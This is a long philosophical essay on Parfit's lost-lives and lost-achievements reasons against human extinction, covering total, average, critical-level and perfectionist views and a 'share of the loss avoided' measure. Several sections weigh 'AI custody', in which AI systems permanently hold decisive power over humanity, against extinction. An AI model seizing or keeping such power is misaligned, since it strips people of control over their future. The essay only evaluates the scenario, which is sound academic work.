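# Lost lives and lost achievements as reasons against human extinction, and what survival under AI control would save

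## Parfit's comparison, his two reasons, and the case of AI custody

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and would also prevent everything that later people might have done and enjoyed. Philosophers disagree about what the second loss consists of and how much it adds to the first. Much of the modern debate goes back to the last two pages of *Reasons and Persons*, where Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone.

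The 99 percent war is clearly worse than peace, and the 100 percent war is worse still. It is harder to say which of the two differences is greater. Parfit thought most people would pick the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he held that the difference between the 99 percent war and the 100 percent war is "very much greater".

If only the deaths mattered, Parfit would be wrong, since the first step kills 99 people for every one that the second step adds. His claim therefore has to rest on what comes after the war. He pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity does not destroy itself, its history so far may be a tiny part of the whole. The "may" is needed because a habitable planet makes a long history possible but does not guarantee one. On a scale where the whole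 possible history lasts a day, he put the part already past at a fraction of a second. (Even if civilization is ten thousand years old, its share of a billion years comes to about 0.86 seconds.) The 99 percent war would interrupt this history near its beginning, whereas the 100 percent war would end it there.

Parfit named two groups who would share his verdict but have little else in common. The first is classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness. For them, killing everyone would be bad mostly because it would prevent the happiness of all future people. Parfit cited the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought the destruction of mankind would be by far the greatest conceivable crime. The utilitarians' reason, which this report calls the reason from lives, is that extinction would be especially bad because vast numbers of good future lives would never be lived.

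The other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness. Its members care about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", which Parfit listed as the sciences, the arts and moral progress, meaning a continued advance towards a wholly just world-wide community. They think the highest achievements of these kinds matter most, and they expect those achievements to come in the future. For them, extinction is especially bad because it would prevent those achievements. We can call this the reason from achievements.

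The two groups value the billion years for different reasons. For a utilitarian, a future twice as long, with the same population and level of happiness, contains twice as much of what matters. The second group values the years as time in which to improve, so doubling them need not double what matters. Parfit placed the highest achievements in "future centuries", a small part of a billion years. Someone who shares this outlook could think the next ten thousand years far more important than the 999 million after them.

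### Why a war that kills 99 percent is less bad

Parfit did not describe the aftermath of the 99 percent war, but his argument depends on the survivors recovering. It is easy to believe that their numbers would recover, given enough time. One percent of eight billion people is 80 million, and a population of that size growing by 1 percent a year would reach eight billion again in about 460 years. At a tenth of that rate it would take about 4,600 years, which is still less than one part in 200,000 of the time available. Universities, laboratories and courts might take longer to rebuild than the population, but there is ample time for that too.

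If humanity recovers, the survivors' descendants will live the future lives and also make the future discoveries, so recovery restores what each group cares about. The utilitarian and the person who values the ideal goods therefore agree on the order of the three outcomes and the rough size of the gaps between them, and nothing in the example could make them disagree.

The comparison changes if the survivors never recover. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) lists disasters that seem about as bad as extinction even though people survive them. One is a nuclear war or a pandemic that leaves a much smaller population at subsistence level, where advanced civilization never emerges again. If the 99 percent war ended like that, it would be much closer in badness to the 100 percent war than to peace. The two reasons would also begin to apply unequally,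 because millions of years of subsistence farming would contain a great many lives, some of them presumably good, but very little scientific achievement.

The death toll is therefore a poor guide to a catastrophe's long-term harm. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that two disasters with similar losses can lead to very different futures if one leaves knowledge, coordination and the means of rebuilding in place and the other removes them permanently.

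### Survival without recovery

AI custody is a lasting state in which humans survive but AI systems hold all decisive power over them and their future. Its comparison case is free survival, in which humanity survives and keeps control of its future.

The word "lasting" excludes many cases. Sienicki and Sienicki define a closely related idea, permanent human disempowerment, by two conditions: humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization, and it has no realistic way to regain it. Heavy dependence on machines does not meet this test, and neither does delegation that people can revoke or a loss of control that ends. The word "decisive" also matters, because people in custody might keep parliaments, elections and courts, and lack only the ability to change the arrangement under which they live.

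Custody also differs from rule by human dictators who use AI. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and whose rule AI technology makes permanent, but only the inner circle knows that it is permanent. Everyone else goes on rationally hoping for a rebellion that can never succeed. Her example is not custody, because some humans still hold power, but people in custody could also live for generations without knowing that it was permanent.

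The definition leaves almost everything else open. There might be ten thousand people in custody or ten billion. They might live in comfort or in misery, and they might or might not have the freedom, tools and motive to do original work. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a mild version, in which humans permanently lose power but survive, and live as well as rather meagre resources allow. The AI systems care at least slightly about human welfare, and keeping humans alive takes few of their resources. Humanity ends up with a tiny part of the cosmic resources it might have had. The post presents this as a likely outcome of present AI development. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment written for governments, is more cautious. It lists the marginalisation of humanity and its extinction as separate hypothetical results of losing control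 of AI, and adds that researchers have described the routes to catastrophe only in broad terms. One can compare the value of custody with that of extinction without first settling how likely either is.

Under AI custody, humanity never regains control, though possibly nobody dies, whereas in Parfit's middle outcome humanity recovers from a war that kills 99 percent of people. Sienicki and Sienicki draw the same contrast, writing that "large, healthy populations could remain permanently disempowered" while survivors of an enormous disaster might still recover.

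Losing control to AI may hardly matter in itself to people whose concern is lost lives, because a happy life under guardianship is still a happy life. It may matter a great deal to those whose concern is lost achievements, if people without power over their future stop making discoveries, or stop making moral progress because they no longer govern anything. Neither effect is certain, since AI systems might keep very few humans alive, which would be bad by the first group's standard, or might let human science flourish, which would be good by the second's. Still, the two groups could disagree about AI custody, which they could not do in the war example.

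### Catastrophes that leave people alive

The three war outcomes differ only in how many people die, so AI custody does not fit among them. It does fit into the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification of existential catastrophes. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts these catastrophes into four classes by their relation to technological maturity, which is roughly a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. In human extinction, the only class that requires everyone to die, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realization, it reaches maturity, but in a dismal and irreparable form. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

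Custody could be either permanent stagnation or flawed realization. It would be permanent stagnation if the AI systems held technology near its present level. A war that killed 99 percent of people would also belong in that class if humanity never recovered. Custody would look more like flawed realization if the AI systems took technology to its limits but people got little of value from it. This seems the more natural fit for systems powerful enough to hold humanity in custody.

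In both cases, however, describing an outcome as dismal already judges its value, and the definition of custody contains no such judgement. The same problem arises with Toby Ord's scheme in *The precipice* (2020), which divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible condition that has, in Ord's words, "little or no value". Classifying custody as a dystopia therefore assumes an answer to the question of how much value it has. If several billion healthy and contented people lived in custody, the outcome might be a dystopia by the standard of the ideal goods but most of the way to a good future by a utilitarian's count. Bostrom's classes show that a catastrophe need not kill everyone, but we still need a measure of how close custody comes to extinction.

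### The share of the loss avoided

The measure is this reference's own device:

share of the loss avoided = (value of custody − value of extinction) ÷ (value of free survival − value of extinction)

The denominator is everything that would be lost if humanity went extinct instead of surviving free, and the numerator is how much of that custody would keep. A share of 1 means that custody is as good as free survival, 0 means that it is no better than extinction, and a negative share means that it is worse than extinction. A utilitarian would give custody a negative share if the lives in it held more suffering than happiness. The share could exceed 1 if AI systems managed human affairs better than humans would have.

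The formula can be applied to Parfit's own example if the 99 percent war replaces custody and peace replaces free survival. Let *a* be the size of the step from peace to the 99 percent war, and *b* the size of the step from there to extinction. The share of extinction's loss that the war avoids is then *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Someone who counts only the deaths gets 1/100, and anyone who thinks the first step is larger gets less than one half. Parfit thinks *b* is very much greater than *a*, so he gets a number close to 1. On his view, a war that killed 99 percent of humanity would still avoid nearly all of the loss. Custody might kill nobody, but it is far from obvious that it would avoid as much of the loss.

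Greaves uses a similar fraction. On one of her candidate definitions, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where the total is the value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. She suggests a threshold of 90 percent but allows that 50 percent would also be reasonable. Her fraction and the share of the loss avoided both compare only differences in value, so neither requires a zero point on the scale. If her baseline were free survival, the fraction lost would be 1 minus the share. Custody would then count as an existential catastrophe if its share were below 0.1 on the 90 percent threshold, or below 0.5 on the 50 percent threshold.

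Her baseline is the expected future, the probability-weighted average of everything that might happen. It already includes some chance of collapse, tyranny and custody itself. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, free survival 100, the expected future 60 and custody 30. Custody then loses 70 percent of the value of free survival but only half the value of the expected future. Measuring against free survival makes custody look worse, but it isolates how much value is lost by losing control. Measuring against the expected future shows this less clearly, because that average already includes some loss of control.

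The formula also assumes that extinction is a loss. Greaves notes that this is controversial: some theories give little or no weight to the absence of people who would never exist, others put preventing suffering far ahead of happiness, and some writers think animals would be better off without us. If extinction is no worse than free survival, the denominator is zero or negative and the share is not useful. Both of Parfit's groups avoid this problem because they accept that extinction would be a very great loss.

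But they will put different values into the formula, so it has to be worked out twice. Suppose that under AI custody there would be a tenth as many people as under free survival, all just as happy, but no new science, art or moral progress. The share is 0.1 if we count only lives and 0 if we count only achievements. A utilitarian would greatly prefer this custody to extinction, since a tenth of a vast loss is still vast. Someone who cared only about the ideal goods would have no reason to prefer either.

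In such a case custody defeats the reason from achievements in two senses. It destroys the good in question, because the achievements never come. It therefore also removes the reason's force in the choice between custody and extinction, since a good that is wholly lost in both outcomes cannot rank one above the other. (Achievements made before custody began are the same in both outcomes, so they don't affect the comparison.) For the reason from lives, the good that matters is the happiness that remains after subtracting the suffering. A custody in which some people's misery exactly cancelled other people's happiness would therefore also get a share of 0, although it contained plenty of happiness.

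A reason that is defeated in one comparison can still apply in others. People who value only the ideal goods can still say that free survival is far better than custody, and they may be the first to call custody a catastrophe. But the more completely they think custody would end human achievement, the less reason achievement alone gives them to prefer custody to extinction.

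## The reason from lost future lives

The utilitarians' reason rests on what Parfit called "the vast reduction of the possible sum of happiness". Utilitarians give a person's happiness the same weight whenever that person lives, and the people still to come could vastly outnumber the living. If future lives are good on average, their total happiness would far exceed anything the present generation stands to lose.

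### What Sidgwick wrote

Sidgwick's remark about the greatest conceivable crime was narrower than Parfit's report of it. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick wrote that utilitarians would have to regard it as the worst crime imaginable if everyone refused to have children. He was discussing celibacy and did not go on to develop a theory of extinction. Kant had held that a right act is one whose principle the agent could will as a universal law. Humanity would end if everyone chose celibacy, so Kant's test can seem to forbid anyone from choosing it. Sidgwick answered that one person's celibacy does no harm because there is no danger that too many others will follow.

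Parfit therefore replaced childlessness with destruction and added "by far". Neither change matters much. A utilitarian who condemns the loss of all future generations when nobody is killed will condemn it at least as strongly if everybody is killed. Sidgwick's case isolates the reason from lost future lives better than a nuclear war does. Nobody dies early, and everyone alive may be content with the choice, so the crime must lie entirely in the lives that never begin, apart from the hardships of a last generation growing old alone.

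Parfit also left out Sidgwick's qualification that his claim depended on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. This omission matters more, because without that belief, the planet might still hold a great deal of what utilitarians value after human extinction.

Elsewhere in the book Sidgwick stated the principle behind the remark, which is that a population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is highest. Economists of Malthus's school often assumed that it should stop growing when average happiness is highest. On Sidgwick's principle, known as the total view, a population of two billion with 6 units of happiness each is better than a population of one billion with 10 each, because the total is 12 billion units rather than 10 billion.

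### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom estimated how many lives Parfit's billion years could contain. If the Earth supports a billion people at a time, an eighth of today's population, and each lives for 100 years, then a billion years, or ten million centuries, would contain 10¹⁶ lives. That is 1.25 million future lives for each person now alive. Even if a future life counted for only a thousandth as much as a present one, future lives would together count for more than a thousand times as much as present ones.

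Bostrom calls this his most conservative estimate, because it ignores both the settlement of space and minds that run on computers. If biological humans spread through the accessible universe, his lower bound is 10³⁴ life-years. If future minds run mainly on computers, it is 10⁵⁴ subjective life-years of emulated human brains, though whether happy minds of that kind should count is a separate question. At 100 years per life, these bounds come to 10³² and 10⁵² lives.

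Tiny probabilities become important when multiplied by numbers this large. Bostrom infers that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸.

But 10¹⁶ is the number of lives that could be lived, and the number we should expect may be far smaller. If humanity faced a constant 1 percent chance of extinction every century, it would last about 100 more centuries on average. At a billion lives a century, that would be 10¹¹ expected lives, a hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's figure. We can expect a much longer future only if the risk falls and stays low. Ord thinks the present risk cannot last more than a few centuries, because humanity will either reduce it or die out.

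The number of lives lost also depends on how the population would have changed without extinction. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, argue that the usual case for prioritizing extinction prevention rests on an assumption about how world population behaves, and that in standard population models preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective. If today's population of eight billion shrank by half a percent a year indefinitely, future years of life would add up to about 16 billion lives of 100 years. Losing them would be a great loss, but that is only twice the present population. The most extreme claims about lost lives require a population that holds steady or grows for a very long time.

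### Whether adding a good life makes the world better

The number of lost future lives, however large, matters only if adding a good life makes the world better. Philosophers disagree about this more than about any other part of the argument. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) examines what the main theories on this question imply about extinction. He also prepared a shorter version, *Would a world without us be worse?*, for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*.

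An invented example shows the differences, using a scale on which a life at level 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, at an average level of 8, and that survival would add 10¹⁶ lives at level 10.

| View | How it ranks outcomes | What extinction would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Total | By the sum of well-being | 10¹⁷ units |
| Critical-level, with the level at 4 | By the sum of each person's well-being minus 4 | 6 × 10¹⁶ units |
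| Critical-level, with the level at 12 | By the sum of each person's well-being minus 12 | Less than nothing: survival is worse by 2 × 10¹⁶ units |
| Average | By well-being per person, over everyone who ever lives | About 2 points of average well-being |
| Procreation asymmetry | Bad lives make an outcome worse; good lives make it neither better nor worse | Nothing, so far as the good lives go |

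The argument is strongest on the total view, which holds that each extra good life adds the same amount of value however many there already are. On this view, losing a future with twice as many equally good lives is twice as bad.

Critical-level views still add up value across lives, but they hold that a new life improves the world only if its well-being is above some fixed level. A life that is worth living but falls below that level makes the world worse. Extinction is still a vast loss if future people would live well above the level, but if they would live just below it, the same 10¹⁶ lives become a vast reason in favour of extinction. This is hard to accept because the people living those lives may be glad to have them.

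On the average view, adding more future people soon makes little difference. In the example, survival raises average well-being from 8 to almost exactly 10. If the future held only a thousandth as many people, the average would still reach about 9.98, so losing 99.9 percent of the future lives would reduce the gain by only about 1 percent. Extinction is bad on this view if later people would be better off than earlier ones, and good if they would be worse off, even if all of them had lives worth living. Variable value theory, a compromise between the total and average views, multiplies the average by a factor that grows with the population but levels off. It behaves like the total view when few people have lived and like the average view when very many have.

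Parfit thought the average view had absurd implications. In one of his cases, tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing, and any children born would suffer slightly less than their parents. Since the children would raise the average, the view implies that it is better to have them. Most specialists reject this implication, but other people may not. When Mogensen and several colleagues asked non-philosophers to compare concrete populations, they tended to prefer adding miserable people if this raised the average. When asked about this in the abstract, they leaned mildly the other way, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), where 4 was neutral.

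The procreation asymmetry is the view that we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones, which contradicts the premise. It fits ordinary judgements about having children. A couple should not conceive a child who they know would live for a few years in pain that nobody could relieve, but a couple who could have a happy child seem to do nothing wrong if they decide not to.

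It is tempting to conclude that the asymmetry makes extinction desirable. Any long future will contain some miserable people, and their misery counts against it, while the happiness of the rest counts for nothing. Mogensen argues that this is a mistake, because it assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall. His example compares three outcomes:

- Afryea exists alone, at level 5.
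- Afryea is at 5 and Beom-seok also exists, at 1.
- Afryea and Beom-seok are both at 4.

The third outcome is better than the second, because the same two people exist in both, and in the third their total wellbeing is higher and equally shared. The second is not worse than the first, because adding a life worth living is neutral. So the third is not worse than the first. But the third differs from the first only in that Afryea is worse off, which is bad, and Beom-seok exists, which is neutral. The neutral addition has therefore cancelled the loss. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

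Greedy neutrality can cancel good things as well. Suppose Afryea is instead at 6 in the second outcome, and both people are at 5 in the third. The third is now better than the second but, by neutrality, no better than the first. So the second cannot be better than the first, even though Afryea is better off in it. Mogensen infers that the neutral lives in a long human future could also cancel any other values that count in its favor. This is a problem for anyone who gives up the reason from lives and hopes to rely on science and art instead, because those achievements would come with an enormous number of neutral lives, which on this view might cancel the achievements' value.

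### The Repugnant Conclusion

If the asymmetry seems unacceptable, the total view looks attractive again, but it has a well-known problem. Parfit asks us to imagine ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life. On the total view, some much larger population would be better even though everyone in it had a life barely worth living. Similarly, he remarks, the greatest mass of milk might be in a heap of bottles that hold one drop each. He called this implication of the total view the Repugnant Conclusion and found it very hard to accept.

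So Parfit could not simply adopt the utilitarian reason he described at the end of the same book. He thought we should reject the total view if we could find a better theory, and he admitted he had not found one. His later reply, which gives special weight to the best things in life, is closer to the reason from achievements.

On the total view, both of Parfit's populations are far better than none, so the Repugnant Conclusion does not make extinction less bad. It matters because it shows what the total view would accept in place of a good future. More than 10¹⁸ lives at level 1, for example, would be better than 10¹⁶ lives at level 100. If humans filled the accessible universe with 10³² lives, each could be worth a trillionth of a life on Earth and the total would still be ten thousand times that of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth. By the same reasoning, a vast, drab population under AI custody could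 outrank a smaller, free population with excellent lives.

Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that formal proofs show we can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by rejecting some other principle. Critical-level views avoid it by counting the addition of lives barely worth living as a change for the worse. We could also keep the total view but divide well-being into higher and lower pleasures, comparing the lower only when the totals of the higher are equal. No number of drab lives could then outweigh good ones, but the smallest gain in total higher pleasures would also outweigh any loss of lower ones.

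Mogensen points out that human survival may involve a choice of this kind. Humans displace wild animals. Over about forty years, land vertebrate numbers fell by 28 percent on average and marine vertebrate numbers by 22 percent. Suppose that most wild animals have lives just worth living, and that far more of them would exist without us. Humanity is then a smaller population with better lives than the animals it displaces, and on the total view our extinction might be an improvement. Sidgwick's qualification about animals therefore matters. Mogensen does not claim to have calculated the totals, and they could easily favour our survival. One reason is that in roughly a billion years the brightening Sun will threaten all life on Earth, and perhaps only our descendants' technology could save it.

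Critical-level views avoid that result but have a stranger implication. If most wild animals fall below the critical level, the world is better without them, and our destruction of wildlife counts in our favour. Some defenders of these views propose a lower level for simpler creatures, perhaps zero for animals that live only in the present. But this brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, because a large enough number of barely contented ants would then be better than any population of flourishing humans.

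### Whether the future would be good

So far we have assumed that the future lives would be good. Parfit returned to this assumption near the end of *On What Matters* (2011), where he asked whether the good in human history would outweigh the bad. He discussed the question briefly and leaned towards yes, writing that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen observes that "might" is much weaker than "will". It means only that a very good future is possible, but a utilitarian needs to know how good the future is likely to be.

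Some philosophers expect the future to be bad. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life. Todd May thinks we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because people torment animals and he expects this to continue and probably grow. His worry applies even if human lives are good, as long as they cause enough harm to other creatures.

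The total view can support either hope or fear about the future, because the number of lives multiplies the balance of good and bad in them, whether that balance is positive or negative. If bad lives are as bad as good lives are good, the future is worth having so long as fewer than half of its lives are bad. If a bad life is nine times as bad as a good life is good, the limit drops to one in ten. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a small error about the proportion of bad lives could lead us to judge extinction an immense loss when it would be an immense relief.

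This calculation also assumes that enough happiness can make up for any suffering. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) sets out an argument from plausible principles that, when we compare populations, there is some depth of suffering for which no amount of well-being can compensate. If that is right, a future containing such suffering could be worse than extinction even if nearly everyone in it was happy.

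## The reason from lost achievements

Disputes about future lives are mostly about how to add up well-being. People who value the ideal goods avoid many of these disputes, since they see little value in the sum of well-being. But they need a view about how to add up achievements, and Parfit did not give them one. He described their position in a few sentences near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, which contain several claims that could be true or false separately.

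### What the passage claims

Parfit wrote that these people believe there is "little value in the mere sum of happiness". But a little value in each life's happiness could add up to a lot over a billion years. Suppose that one great discovery is worth as much as the happiness of a million lives. The happiness of 10¹⁶ future lives would still be worth ten billion such discoveries, so extinction could easily be bad mainly because of the lost happiness, as utilitarians believe. To rule this out, people who value the ideal goods have to say either that extra happiness adds less and less value as the number of lives grows, or that no amount of happiness can outweigh the highest achievements. Parfit did not say which they would choose.

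They care instead about science, art and moral progress. This view belongs to a family that philosophers call perfectionism, which holds that excellence is good in itself, apart from any happiness it brings. Mogensen also includes excellence in politics and sport. Moral progress is unusual on Parfit's list because it has an end point. A worldwide community that was already wholly just could advance no further, whereas nobody knows of a point at which music or mathematics would be finished.

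Parfit also wrote that "what matters most would be the highest achievements". Mogensen reads this as a maximax rule, which ranks histories only by the highest achievement each contains. Parfit's words also fit a weaker view, on which the highest achievements matter most but lesser ones still matter somewhat.

The remaining claim is Parfit's prediction that the highest achievements "would come in future centuries". Extinction can prevent these achievements only if they haven't happened yet. To support the prediction, Parfit argued only that there *could* be higher achievements in the arts, the sciences and the struggle for a just world, which doesn't show that they would come.

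### Why Parfit expected most from ethics

Parfit thought progress could be greatest in the least advanced art or science, which he took to be non-religious ethics, the study of right and wrong without any appeal to God. Hardly anyone had made it their life's work. His only suggestions from the ancient world were Buddha, Confucius and a few Greeks and Romans. His next examples, more than a thousand years later, were a few modern atheists, including Hume and Sidgwick. The atheists who became professional moral philosophers after Sidgwick mostly studied the meaning of moral language and whether ethics is objective, rather than which acts are right. Many people had worked systematically on that last question only since about 1960, barely a generation before Parfit's book appeared.

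He blamed this late start on religious belief, which he said had prevented the free development of moral reasoning. His own book left four problems unsolved, including the Repugnant Conclusion, and he hoped for a "Unified Theory" that would resolve our moral disagreements.

However, a young subject will not necessarily have a great future. Ethics might be undeveloped because its questions are very hard or because some have no answers, and Parfit allowed that part of morality might be subjective. He concluded only that high hopes are not irrational, since we cannot know how ethics will develop. The study of ethics also differs from moral progress as he defined it. A correct moral theory would be an intellectual achievement, like a theory in physics, and people might discover it and then fail to live by it.

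### Sidgwick's own view of ideal goods

The phrase "ideal goods" comes from *The Methods of Ethics*, where Sidgwick used it to describe a view that he then rejected. The goods were knowing truth, contemplating beauty, and acting freely or virtuously. None of these requires anything new. A student who follows an old proof knows a truth, and someone listening to a Bach cantata contemplates beauty. Parfit replaced these states of individual people with sciences and arts that humanity advances over time, and left out freedom.

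Sidgwick took this view seriously, noting that a man may prefer the truth to comfortable fictions even if the truth is more painful, or poverty and freedom to luxurious servitude. Such a man cannot be choosing the more pleasant experience. He wants a certain relation between his mind and the world, so if he later learned that what he took for truth was false, he would think he had chosen wrongly, even though his experience at the time would have been exactly the same.

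But Sidgwick denied that such relations are good in themselves. He thought that when we reflect calmly, we can justify the importance we attach to them only by their contribution to the happiness of sentient beings. He also appealed to common opinion, since people seemed to him to praise the ideal goods roughly in proportion to the pleasure these goods produce. Knowledge was the harder case, because people respect research that has no obvious use. Sidgwick replied that such research has often turned out to be useful later. And when people seriously questioned whether some kind of research was legitimate, as they had recently done with vivisection, both sides generally argued about its effects on happiness. He admitted that the appeal to common opinion was not conclusive, since several cultivated people did value knowledge and art for their own sake.

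Sidgwick even had a utilitarian explanation of why people should pursue truth or beauty for its own sake. People tend to be happier when they are absorbed in something other than happiness, so this pursuit can be rational even if happiness is the final standard. If he was right, lost achievements are bad because of the happiness that goes with them, which utilitarians have already counted. He therefore belongs entirely to Parfit's utilitarian group, and the people who value the ideal goods have borrowed only his phrase, not his view.

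They also inherit a problem from him. Sidgwick said that anyone who rejects happiness as the common standard must explain how to compare truth with beauty, and either with happiness. He had found no systematic answer that deserved serious consideration. The exchange rate of one discovery for a million lives was arbitrary, and it is hard to say what would make another rate more accurate. Giving achievements absolute priority over happiness removes the need for a rate, but then the smallest gain in achievement could justify any amount of misery.

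Elsewhere Sidgwick claimed that nothing has value except in relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness. By that standard, a great library that outlasted all its readers would be worthless, and extinction would end the value of old achievements as well as prevent new ones. G. E. Moore disputed Sidgwick's claim in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903).

### A world without Mozart

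Parfit returned to these ideas in a 1986 essay on overpopulation, while looking for a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He imagined choosing for himself between a century of life of extremely high quality and an endless life that was always barely worth living. The endless life would contain nothing bad, but its only good things would be muzak and potatoes. If every drab day adds the same small amount of value, the endless life must eventually contain more value than the century. Parfit still thought the century was better in kind, so that no number of drab days could equal it.

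He then considered a similar claim about whole populations. He used "the best things in life" to mean the best creative activity and aesthetic experience, the best relationships, and whatever else does most to make life worth living. In some steps of the argument he wanted to block, the best-off people lose a little and an equally large group of worse-off people gain much more. Each step in the argument seems to be an improvement, but the series ends in the Repugnant Conclusion.

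Suppose that the world also loses Mozart's music at the first of these steps, then Haydn's, then Venice, then Verona. Parfit's perfectionist says that such a change is for the worse even if it brings a great net benefit to the people it affects. If a million people each lose one unit of well-being and another million each gain ten, the total rises by nine million units, but the world is worse because Mozart's music has gone. (The best-off might lose only a little because they would hear many more performances of Haydn.)

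The perfectionist has to object at the start of the series. Near the end, the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and nobody should deny great benefits to the worst-off people to save that. But there is no obvious place in between to stop objecting. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, and other composers are not far below Haydn. If enough slightly worse music can always make up for the loss of better music, we can get from Mozart to muzak in small steps. Parfit saw this difficulty and admitted that his view sometimes seemed crazy to him. He also thought it wrong to rank preventing great suffering wholly below the best things in life.

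Three decades later, Parfit (2016) described a successor, the Imprecise Lexical View, which concerns lives instead of music or cities. He held that each extra life worth living adds value, with no limit to the total, but that many people with a high quality of life would be better than any number of people whose lives were much less good.

Parfit's 1986 essay also changed the loss to be regretted, from achievements that would never come, as in 1984, to the disappearance of things people already have. A society that played Mozart well for a million years but never composed anything would keep this part of what Parfit valued in 1986, but would gain none of the new art hoped for by the group he described in 1984. Extinction would deprive the world of both, while survival under AI control might preserve at least one.

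### Ways of adding up achievements

Neither of Parfit's discussions contains a complete rule for comparing whole histories. The philosopher Thomas Hurka examined several candidates in *Perfectionism* (1993). A simple example with two possible histories shows how widely these rules differ. Each history consists of eras with equal numbers of people, and each era has a score for its achievements. In the short history, humanity dies out after three eras that score 60, 90 and 100. The long history begins with the same three eras and continues for ninety-seven more that score 50 each.

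| Rule | Short history | Long history | Better history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximax (highest score only) | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| Sum | 250 | 5,100 | Long |
| Average | 83.3 | 51 | Short |
| Sum, if the later eras only repeat earlier achievements and repetitions count for nothing | 250 | 250 | Neither |

Mogensen finds the maximax rule in Parfit's passage and refers to Hurka's criticism of it. One difficulty is that maximax counts only the highest score, so it ranks a history in which one era scores 101 and ninety-nine score nothing above a history in which all hundred eras score 100. The rule is also associated with Nietzsche, although *Nietzsche as perfectionist* describes the perfection of his noble type as an individual ideal that nobody else can share. If perfection were like that, it is not clear that there would be a single scale on which to find the highest score.

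Adding up the scores has the opposite fault. It implies that enough competent greeting-card verse would be worth more than *King Lear*, just as the total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Perfectionism*, Hurka argues that such conclusions are even more repellent for achievements than for other values.

Averaging avoids this, and Mogensen gives an example in its favour. Francis Ford Coppola made *The Godfather* in 1972, its first sequel and *The Conversation* in 1974, and *Apocalypse Now* in 1979. Mogensen suggests that his career might have been a greater achievement if he had then retired to make wine. Some of his later films are achievements by ordinary standards, but they are well below the level of these four. Adding lower-quality films may not make a career better, even though more happiness always seems better than less.

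However, the example may instead show that decline seems bad, whatever the average. If Coppola had made his weaker films first and then the four great ones, the average would be the same, but few people would wish that he had never made the weaker ones. It is also unclear that we should judge the human race as we judge one director. Coppola's later films seem to diminish something he made, but it is less obvious that a dull composer born in the year 3000 would diminish Bach.

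Hurka himself defended a view between the average and the sum, on which each further achievement adds value, but adds less as the number of achievements grows. He had proposed something similar for population in *Value and population size* (Hurka 1983), where he wrote that many of us think extra people add more value when there are few people than when there are many.

One way to build such a view is to adapt variable value theory so that the factor multiplying the average grows with the number of eras. If the factor is 1.75 after three eras and 2 after a hundred, the short history is better, by 146 to 102. If it is 3 after three eras and 30 after a hundred, the long history is better, by 1,530 to 250. Hurka's kind of view can therefore support either history, and the case for a long human future depends on how quickly the value of further achievement diminishes.

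On Mogensen's account of the single-peak principle, the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem is worth most, and the value of repeating it falls towards zero. We can use this to score each achievement, but we need another rule to combine the scores. If repeats are worth little, it also matters how many different achievements are possible. Climbers have reached the top of all fourteen mountains above 8,000 metres, so nobody can be first up any of them again. Later climbers found new firsts, such as reaching the summits in winter or without bottled oxygen. Whether achievements run out depends partly on how finely we distinguish them and on whether the narrower ones are worth much.

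### How achievement can count against survival

Pleasure has an opposite, pain, which makes a life worse, but excellence seems to have no such opposite. In Hurka's theory of narrow perfectionism, the good is the full development of the capacities central to human nature. A person can develop her ability to reason a great deal, a little or not at all, but not to a negative degree. Similarly, a poor chess player has achieved less than a grandmaster, but her achievement is not negative.

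Mogensen shows that achievement can count in favour of extinction even if every era's score is zero or higher. Further eras then cannot reduce the sum or the highest score, but they can reduce the average. In the long history, each of the ninety-seven later eras achieves something, but together they lower the average from 83.3 to 51. Someone who cares about the average should therefore prefer that humanity had died out after the third era. A perfectionist could reach the same verdict by setting a critical level for achievement.

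Mogensen compares this preference with the choice of Achilles, who could have a short, glorious life at Troy or a long, contented one at home. He suspects that perfectionist ideals influence our thinking about the future more than people usually acknowledge, and he cites Ord's description of humanity's potential as "vast and glorious".

Averaging supports Achilles only if later people achieve less than earlier ones. Cultural pessimists have long predicted this because they think modern life makes comfort too easy and distractions too plentiful. The single-peak principle gives a more abstract reason to expect this decline, because the value of what people do must eventually fall if they use up the important firsts.

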